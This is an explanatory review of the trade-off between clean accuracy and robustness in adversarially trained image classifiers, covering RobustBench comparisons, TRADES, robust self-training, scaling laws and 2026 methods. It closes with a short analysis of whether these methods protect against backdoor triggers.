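| Same or similar architecture | 7.6 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 8.5 |
| Best on record, ten most robust models only | 5.9 | 5.7 | 21.2 | 13.1 |

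Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model measures the accuracy a developer gives up by not choosing the most accurate classifier available. But it overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the two models differ in other ways too. The ImageNet record of 91.00% belongs to CoCa, which was trained on billions of outside images, whereas 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no extra data. Bunzel also made the comparison without extra data, but the best accuracy on each dataset did not change, so the filter evidently did not remove models like CoCa.

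Comparing models from the same year, to account for progress in ordinary classification, changes almost nothing because the CIFAR record dates from 2020 and the ImageNet record from 2022. Using the median makes a large difference only where published results vary widely, as on ImageNet, where they range from 38.1% to 91.0%.

The same-architecture comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the training method. It suits a developer who has already chosen a network and wants to know how much clean accuracy it would lose with adversarial training.

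The most robust models are also more accurate than the average robust model (last row). On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ bound, the top ten average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98. In the RobustBench ranking, Mądry and colleagues' network has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, and the current leader has 93.68% and 73.71%. Larger networks and more training data have raised both numbers. Accuracy and robustness still conflict, since even the leader's clean accuracy is almost six points below that of the best ordinary model.

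### Larger bounds and more classes

The four rankings differ in dataset, norm and bound, so they cannot show the effect of the bound alone. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) allows a better comparison because it trained the same networks on ImageNet at several L∞ bounds.

| L∞ bound | ResNet-18, clean accuracy | ResNet-50, clean accuracy | Loss, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
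| Ordinary training | 69.79% | 75.80% | – |
| 0.5/255 | 66.13% | 73.73% | 2.1 points |
| 1/255 | 63.46% | 72.05% | 3.8 points |
| 2/255 | 59.63% | 69.10% | 6.7 points |
| 4/255 | 52.49% | 63.86% | 11.9 points |
| 8/255 | 42.11% | 54.53% | 21.3 points |

Each doubling of the bound multiplied the ResNet-50's accuracy loss by about 1.8. The smaller ResNet-18 lost more at every bound, with a loss of 27.7 points at the largest. At the three smallest L2 bounds tested, the ResNet-50 stayed within about 0.2 points of its accuracy with ordinary training.

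The steady growth fits the non-robust features explanation, since a larger bound lets the attacker reverse more of these features. The L2 ranking on CIFAR-10 probably shows the smallest loss for a similar reason. Its bound of 0.5 is less than a third of the L2 length that an L∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have.

The effect of the number of classes is harder to isolate. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 use the same image size and L∞ bound, but the architectures in the two averages differ. RobustBench lists five methods that trained a WideResNet-28-10 on both datasets. Compared with Bunzel's figures for that network's clean accuracy with ordinary training (96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 80.75% on CIFAR-100), each method lost 1.8 to 2.4 times as many points on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. One of these methods, which added a million synthetic images to each dataset, lost 8.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 18.3 on CIFAR-100.

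A simple calculation shows why more classes should make the accuracy loss larger. Suppose a network confuses an image with any one wrong class 0.25% of the time, independently of the others. It then classifies 97.8% of images correctly with ten classes (nine of them wrong) and 78.1% with a hundred (99 wrong). If adversarial training doubles the chance of each confusion to 0.5%, these accuracies fall to 95.6% and 60.9%, losses of 2.2 and 17.2 points. The calculation exaggerates the difference, because a network can easily rule out most wrong classes.

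CIFAR-100 also has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so part of the larger accuracy loss may come from scarce data. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a smaller average loss than CIFAR-100, but its perturbation bound is half as large. The ResNet-50 figures suggest that ImageNet models would lose far more at 8/255.

### How far the averages can be trusted

About half of the architecture matches are approximations. Some networks popular in adversarial training have no published ordinary accuracy, so Bunzel substituted related ones. For example, he compared the WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34% on CIFAR-10. Leaving out the substitutes changes the average loss by half a point or less on CIFAR-10, but lowers it from 17.5 to 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, where only ten exact matches remain. The ImageNet matches are all exact.

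Even when the architectures match exactly, the measured loss depends on how the ordinary network was trained. Bunzel's value of 96.0% for the WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 comes from the original architecture paper, but RobustBench's ordinary copy scores 94.78%. Using that copy would reduce the loss by 1.2 points for every robust model with this architecture. The ImageNet losses may instead be too small, because Bunzel chose weights from an older training recipe when a better one was available. That may explain why one robust ImageNet model beats its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points.

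The models are also a selective sample. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) excludes some kinds of defence, such as those that make random choices while classifying, because standard attacks test them poorly. Researchers who submit a model mostly want high robust accuracy, and a developer who cared more about clean accuracy could choose a different balance. On the other hand, many leading entries had resources that few developers have. The CIFAR-10 leader used 300 million synthetic images, which RobustBench does not count as extra data.

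Several entries are not typical adversarially trained networks. Three of the ten most robust CIFAR-100 models combine a robust network with an ordinary one. Without them, the top ten's mean clean accuracy would fall from 74.87% to about 71.5%. In the main CIFAR-10 ranking, four defences have a robust accuracy of 1.35% or less, so they lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. One of these has the smallest loss of any exact match, 2.2 points. At the other extreme, a five-layer network trained so that its robustness could be proved mathematically has a clean accuracy of 44.73%. Such cases distort the reported ranges more than the averages. Without the four failed defences, mean clean accuracy would be 87.33% instead of 87.49%.

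Some of Bunzel's figure captions contradict his tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy for a robust CIFAR-10 model, but the average clean accuracy in the table is 87.49%. The tables are the better source, because averaging the 98 entries on RobustBench's page gives the same clean and robust accuracies as the tables.

The loss in clean accuracy also depends heavily on the training method. For the WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, it ranges from 6.9 to 21.5 points at the same bound. The 14-point figure is an average over published models, so a particular developer could lose much more or less.

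### Models from 2025 and 2026

RobustBench's L∞ rankings have hardly changed since Bunzel's newest models appeared. In April 2026, they still had 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 and 38 for CIFAR-100, with no entry from 2025 or 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists the same leaders, a 2024 model on CIFAR-10 and a 2023 model on CIFAR-100.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a newer method outside the rankings, trains one model on unaltered images and several bounds at once. Its WideResNet-28-10 reaches 94.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, within about two points of Bunzel's value for ordinary training, and 48.27% under attack at 8/255. Giving unaltered images more weight raised clean accuracy to 94.56% and lowered robust accuracy to 46.63%. The most robust WideResNet-28-10 in the ranking has 92.16% clean accuracy and 67.73% robust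 accuracy, so the newer model is about two points higher in clean accuracy and about 19 points lower in robust accuracy. The two robust figures are comparable only if the attacks were equally strong.

### Uneven losses between classes

The loss in clean accuracy varies by class. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class, and counted the errors for each class. The table shows the two classes with the most errors and the two with the fewest after ordinary training.

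| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

The adversarially trained network misclassified 15.5% of clean images over all ten classes, but more than a third of the cats. Cats also gained the least protection from the training. Xu and colleagues observed similar gaps on SVHN, with a larger network and with L2 perturbations. They point out that a traffic-sign recogniser could perform well on average and still be unreliable for a few signs.

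Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the hard classes harder. This is clearly true in percentage points, since accuracy fell by 23.5 points for cats and 2.9 for ships. The pattern is weaker in relative terms. The error rate roughly tripled for cats and slightly more than tripled for cars, the easiest class. Much of the gap could therefore come from adversarial training multiplying already unequal error rates by a similar factor.

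To show that adversarial training can do more than that, they analysed two normally distributed classes, one of which is more spread out and therefore harder to classify. Suppose a classifier reduces each input to a single score and chooses a cut-off. Scores average +2 for the hard class and −2 for the easy class, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. A cut-off of −0.34 gives the fewest total errors, misclassifying 12.1% of the hard class and 4.8% of the easy one. If an attacker can move every score by 1 towards the other class, the best cut-off under attack is 0.24. Using this cut-off on unaltered inputs raises the hard class's error to 18.9% and lowers the easy class's to 1.3%.

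In this example the average error rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%, so the shift between the classes is much larger than the overall loss. Xu and colleagues proved that the cut-off always moves this way in their model if the bound is smaller than each feature's average distance from zero. Real networks differ from the model in one respect, as the easy classes in the table also got worse.

Other studies agree that the gap exists but differ on how much of it adversarial training creates. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found differences between classes in ordinary networks too, and adversarial training tended to widen them. Croce and colleagues compared many models from their ranking and found that the relative spread in robust accuracy between classes shrank as average robust accuracy rose, though some training methods produced a wider spread than others with similar average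 robustness. The norm also matters, since the class "deer" lost much of its accuracy under L∞ attacks but not under L2 attacks.

The problem remained open in 2026. *GF-Score* (2026) cites gaps of more than 30 percentage points in robust accuracy between classes and lists several recent attempts to reduce them. Researchers now often report accuracy on the worst class as well as the average. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) does this for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, it instead reports the average over the worst 10% of classes, because each class has only 100 test images and accuracy on the worst class is very low.

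## Can the accuracy loss be reduced?

Researchers have cut the accuracy loss since 2017. The progress is easiest to follow on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ bound of 8/255, the setting with the most entries in Bunzel's comparison. The main steps there came from three papers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced a new training objective, TRADES. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) added unlabelled images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used larger networks and hundreds of millions of generated images.

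| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% | AutoAttack |
| 2017 | The same method | 87.30% | 47.04% | 20-step PGD |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 20-step PGD |
| 2020 | PGD training with 500,000 extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% | 20-step PGD |
| 2020 | TRADES with 500,000 extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% | 20-step PGD |
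| 2024 | Generated images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
| 2024 | MeanSparse, a change to a finished network | 93.6% | 75.28% | AutoAttack |

The first two rows suggest that AutoAttack lowers the score by about three points compared with the other attack, so the gains from 2017 to 2024 are slightly larger than they first appear in the table.

### The TRADES objective

Zhang and colleagues split a model's error under attack into two parts. One is the ordinary error on unaltered images. The other, the boundary error, counts images that the model classifies correctly but that lie so close to the border between classes that a perturbation within the bound can flip the answer. TRADES has one term for each part:

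min over f of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image x. The second is large when the outputs for x and the perturbed image x′ differ, and it does not use the label. The factor 1/λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

Suppose there are two possible labels, and a network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. Mądry and colleagues' loss is computed only on the perturbed image and equals 0.51. A second network that gives 0.6 on both images has the same loss, so the first network's better clean answer does not lower its loss. TRADES adds the clean loss, which is 0.11 for the first network, to a weighted measure of the difference between the network's two outputs. That difference is 0.23 when measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which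 TRADES implementations use. With a weight of 1, the first network's total is 0.33, lower than the second network's 0.51. With a weight of 6, the first network's total rises to 1.46, while the second network's stays at 0.51 because its two outputs are the same.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Weight (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
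| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by four. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only six more points of robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by another five. On a larger network, a weight of 1 gave 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, both slightly higher than for Mądry and colleagues' model.

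TRADES therefore lets a developer choose a balance between accuracy and robustness, but it does much less to remove the conflict between them. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* cites a 2020 finding that plain PGD training reaches comparable balances if the developer changes only the training bound.

### Extra images and generated images

Since the second TRADES term needs no label, it can also use unlabelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues tested a related procedure called robust self-training:

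1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label 500,000 unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

With PGD training, the extra images raised the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 87.3% to 91.8% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network has a clean accuracy of 95.2% without the extra images and 96.4% with them. The loss in clean accuracy therefore fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points when both networks use the same images, or to 3.4 points when only the PGD-trained network uses the extra ones.

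Real images that resemble CIFAR-10 are in limited supply, so researchers turned to image generators. By 2023 they were training on as many as 50 million generated images, and the best robust accuracy had reached 71.07%.

Bartoldson and colleagues then measured how much each ingredient contributes. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results:

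loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. E is the part of the loss that increasing N or D cannot reduce. Poorer images increase both B and E. When the images are good, the formula implies that N and D should increase at about the same rate.

By this rule, the earlier record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total computation, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about one point higher. The paper's best model, a WideResNet-94-16, trained on 500 million samples, with one real image for every seven generated ones. Another network trained only on generated images and still reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy.

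The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the top AI chips of 2024. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations.

### Changing or combining finished networks

The last row of the first table comes from MeanSparse, which suppresses some of the variation in a trained network's internal features around their average. Bunzel's most robust model applies it to a WideResNet-94-16. The gain over Bartoldson and colleagues' network is uncertain, because RobustBench still ranks their network first, at 73.71%. RobustBench therefore presumably uses a score below 75.28% for MeanSparse.

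MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Its clean accuracy of about 95.2% is the highest of the 98 models in this ranking, but it resists attacks less well than the leaders. The simplest version of such a mixture takes a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities for each class, for example with a weight of 0.7 for the robust network and 0.3 for the ordinary one.

If an attack makes the ordinary network give "frog" a probability of 1 for a photo of a horse, the robust network might still give "horse" 0.7 and "frog" 0.2. With weights of 0.7 on the robust network and 0.3 on the ordinary one, the mixture gives "horse" 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and "frog" 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44, so the attack fails. It fails whenever the robust network's lead for the correct class exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 43 points. On an unaltered photo, the robust network may give "frog" a slightly higher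 probability than "horse", and the ordinary network's confident "horse" then determines the answer. The mixture therefore recovers clean accuracy on images where the robust network is unsure, but it loses some robustness on them because an attacker who fools the ordinary network can now change the answer.

### Whether the loss is inherent

All of these gains leave the best robust models below ordinary ones, and researchers disagree about whether the rest of the gap can close.

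Those who think some accuracy loss is unavoidable cite theorems. In the Gaussian model of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every time the number increases by ε. With ε = 0.1, the label is negative from 0 to 0.1, positive from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. A perfect classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, but an attacker who can shift inputs by ε can move every one into a neighbouring interval, so the classifier's error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, and more data would not remove this trade-off.

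Others reply that in such examples the perturbation can change the true class. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that researchers choose bounds small enough that people do not notice the change, so people are already accurate and robust classifiers. Neural networks are also complex enough to represent such a classifier, since they can fit even randomly labelled data.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves a matching result. If the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier gives the correct answer everywhere within r of every input. One such classifier picks the class of the nearest example. This works because an input moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other. The theorem does not apply to the striped example, because the classes there touch.

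The theorem shows that a good classifier exists, but training still has to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that the hard part is learning a robust classifier that works on new data, and that the amount of training data matters greatly.

Raghunathan and colleagues use a small linear problem to show how limited data can cause the accuracy loss even when a perfect solution exists. The version below uses their setup with specific numbers. A model predicts y from three inputs, and the true rule is y = 4a + 0b + 2c. The inputs a and b vary independently around zero, with variances of 1 and 9. When several sets of weights fit the training data, training picks the set with the smallest L2 norm.

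| Training examples (a, b, c) → y | Learned weights | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) → 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 16 |
| The same, plus (1, 1, 0) → 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 40 |
| The same two, plus (0, 1, 0) → 0 | 4, 0, 2 | 0 |

With only the first example, the model gives a and b no weight. Its weight for a is wrong by 4, and since a has variance 1, the average squared error is 4² × 1 = 16. The second example represents the extra examples that adversarial training adds. Its label is correct, but the 4 could have come from either a or b, so the smallest weights that fit split it equally. Both weights are now wrong by 2, and the error is 2² × 1 + 2² × 9 = 40. The model got worse because it put a false weight on b, which varies a lot. With a third example, the model can tell which of the two produced the 4, and the error falls to zero.

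Robust self-training fixes the same problem without a third label. Among the weights that fit both examples, it picks those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. Here those weights are 3.6 for a and 0.4 for b, because a false weight on b would change the predictions most. The error is 0.4² × 1 + 0.4² × 9 = 1.6, compared with 16 for the ordinary model. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear problems of this kind, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model it starts from.

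Their CIFAR-10 experiments support this. The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew, as *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had also reported. For small perturbation bounds, robust self-training had a lower clean error than ordinary training at every training-set size. The loss also depends on the type of perturbation. A WideResNet-40-2 trained against rotations and shifts reached 95.0% clean accuracy, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training, and self-training raised it to 95.8%.

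We don't yet know whether more data would eliminate the accuracy loss at a bound of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on hundreds of millions of images, and its clean accuracy is still about two points below that of ordinary WideResNets. However, generated images may carry less information than new photographs. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a study by Min and others in which the accuracy gap first grows and then vanishes with more training data if the perturbations are small, but remains even with unlimited data if they are large enough to change the correct answer.

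### Perturbed images that mislead people

Whether a perturbation of 8/255 is small depends on how it changes a picture. AutoAttack fooled the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues on 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images. They showed the attacked images to three people and GPT-4, and the people also classified the originals. The people's average accuracy was 25 points lower on the attacked images.

An image counted as still valid if two of the four raters named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By that standard, 727 of the images no longer matched their labels. For 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. The others showed no clear object.

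Assuming people would recognise every image the network got right, the average person would score 90.46% on the attacked test set, close to the ceiling the scaling formula predicts. Removing the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The study is small, and all three people belonged to the research team. CIFAR-10 images are also tiny and blurry, and the attacks targeted an unusually robust network, whose weaknesses tend to resemble human ones. But the result weakens the claim that a person is a perfect robust classifier at this bound. It may also explain part of the loss in clean accuracy. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used during training can produce invalid images too, which would teach the network wrong labels, such as "horse" for a picture of a frog.

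### Methods from 2026

The multi-bound network in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* receives the bound as an extra input, which rescales its internal features. In the main comparison, a WideResNet-28-10 of this kind reached 94.56% clean accuracy and 46.63% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. That looks like a large improvement over plain adversarial training, which reached 86.40% and 45.09%. However, the tester set the extra input to match each test, so the network received the value 0 for clean images and 8/255 for attacked ones. A user would not know which kind had arrived. Tests of a ResNet-18 with a fixed setting show the difference:

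| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting fixed at 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% |
| Setting fixed at 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% |
| Setting matched to each test | 93.85% | 45.16% |
| Plain adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% |

With the setting fixed at 8/255, the method improves on plain adversarial training by about three points of clean accuracy and two of robust accuracy. The robust gain depends on the attack. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the WideResNet-28-10 with the extra input scored 24.47%, while the one given plain adversarial training scored 37.51%. The improvement at the largest bound therefore comes from a weak test, and the paper's claim that the method matches or beats the specialised networks under all three attacks contradicts its own table.

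*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) studies models that find where a photograph was taken by retrieving the most similar picture from a database. The score is the share of photographs for which the top match shows the right place. Two leading models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, scored almost zero after perturbations of 1/255.

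Kira and colleagues fine-tuned both models on attacked photographs and added an anchor to the loss:

‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖²

Here f₀ is the frozen original model and f is the model being trained. The term is small when f's output for the attacked photograph x′ is close to f₀'s output for the clean one. TRADES makes a similar comparison, but it uses the clean output of the network being trained, which can drift.

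On validation data, the anchored models lost about four to eight points of clean accuracy during training. At the chosen checkpoints the loss was 4.6 points for SuperVLAD and 4.7 for BoQ. Plain adversarial training became more robust than this only after losing 14.3 and 13.0 points. These tests used a 10-step PGD attack that pushes the correct match down the ranking. The final tests used a stronger 100-step version with automatic step sizes, on four other datasets. The averages for SuperVLAD were:

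| Model | Clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain adversarial training | 61.7% | 46.4% | 32.0% |
| Anchored training | 71.9% | 46.1% | 22.8% |

Anchoring saved ten points of clean accuracy. It was as robust as plain training at 2/255 but nine points less robust at 4/255. Clean accuracy fell much more on new data than on the validation set, by 12.3 points on average and by up to 24 where the season or lighting had changed. Some of this drop comes from fine-tuning alone, since a SuperVLAD copy trained without any attack lost up to 6.5 points.

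In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images so close to a class boundary that a perturbation of 0.8/255 could change the network's prediction. Perturbing these images less during training hardly affected a ResNet-18's robustness and could raise its clean accuracy, whereas perturbing all the other images less made it much less robust. If this holds generally, part of the usual accuracy loss can be avoided with little loss of robustness.

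Zhaoxin Wang and colleagues adversarially fine-tune only about 5% of a pretrained network's weights, choosing those with the largest gradients under attack. On CIFAR-10, a ViT-B (an image transformer) tuned this way was 3.04 points more accurate on clean images and 2.83 points more accurate under 20-step PGD than one tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices. It was also more robust than a fully fine-tuned ViT-B under four attacks, including AutoAttack.

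### No backdoor tests

None of these studies reports a backdoor test. They measure accuracy on clean images and under bounded perturbations, or in one case under rotations and shifts. Kira and colleagues explicitly leave out patch attacks. It is therefore unknown whether a model that keeps more clean accuracy also keeps the protection against whole-image triggers, or whether it still learns patches too well.

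Extra images reduce the poisoned share of the training data. If 5% of the real images carry a trigger and only one image in eight is real, that share falls to about 0.6%. This dilution may not be enough to stop a patch trigger, because Weng and colleagues' clean-label patch still succeeded 88.9% of the time after adversarial training with 1% of the data poisoned.

A mixture of two networks could have the weaknesses of both. If both trained on the same poisoned data, a patch could fool the robust network outright, while a faint whole-image trigger could fool the ordinary one and determine the mixture's output wherever the robust network has low confidence. A network with an adjustable setting would probably lose its protection against faint triggers when set for accuracy on clean images, and a developer who does not suspect a backdoor has little reason to choose any other setting.
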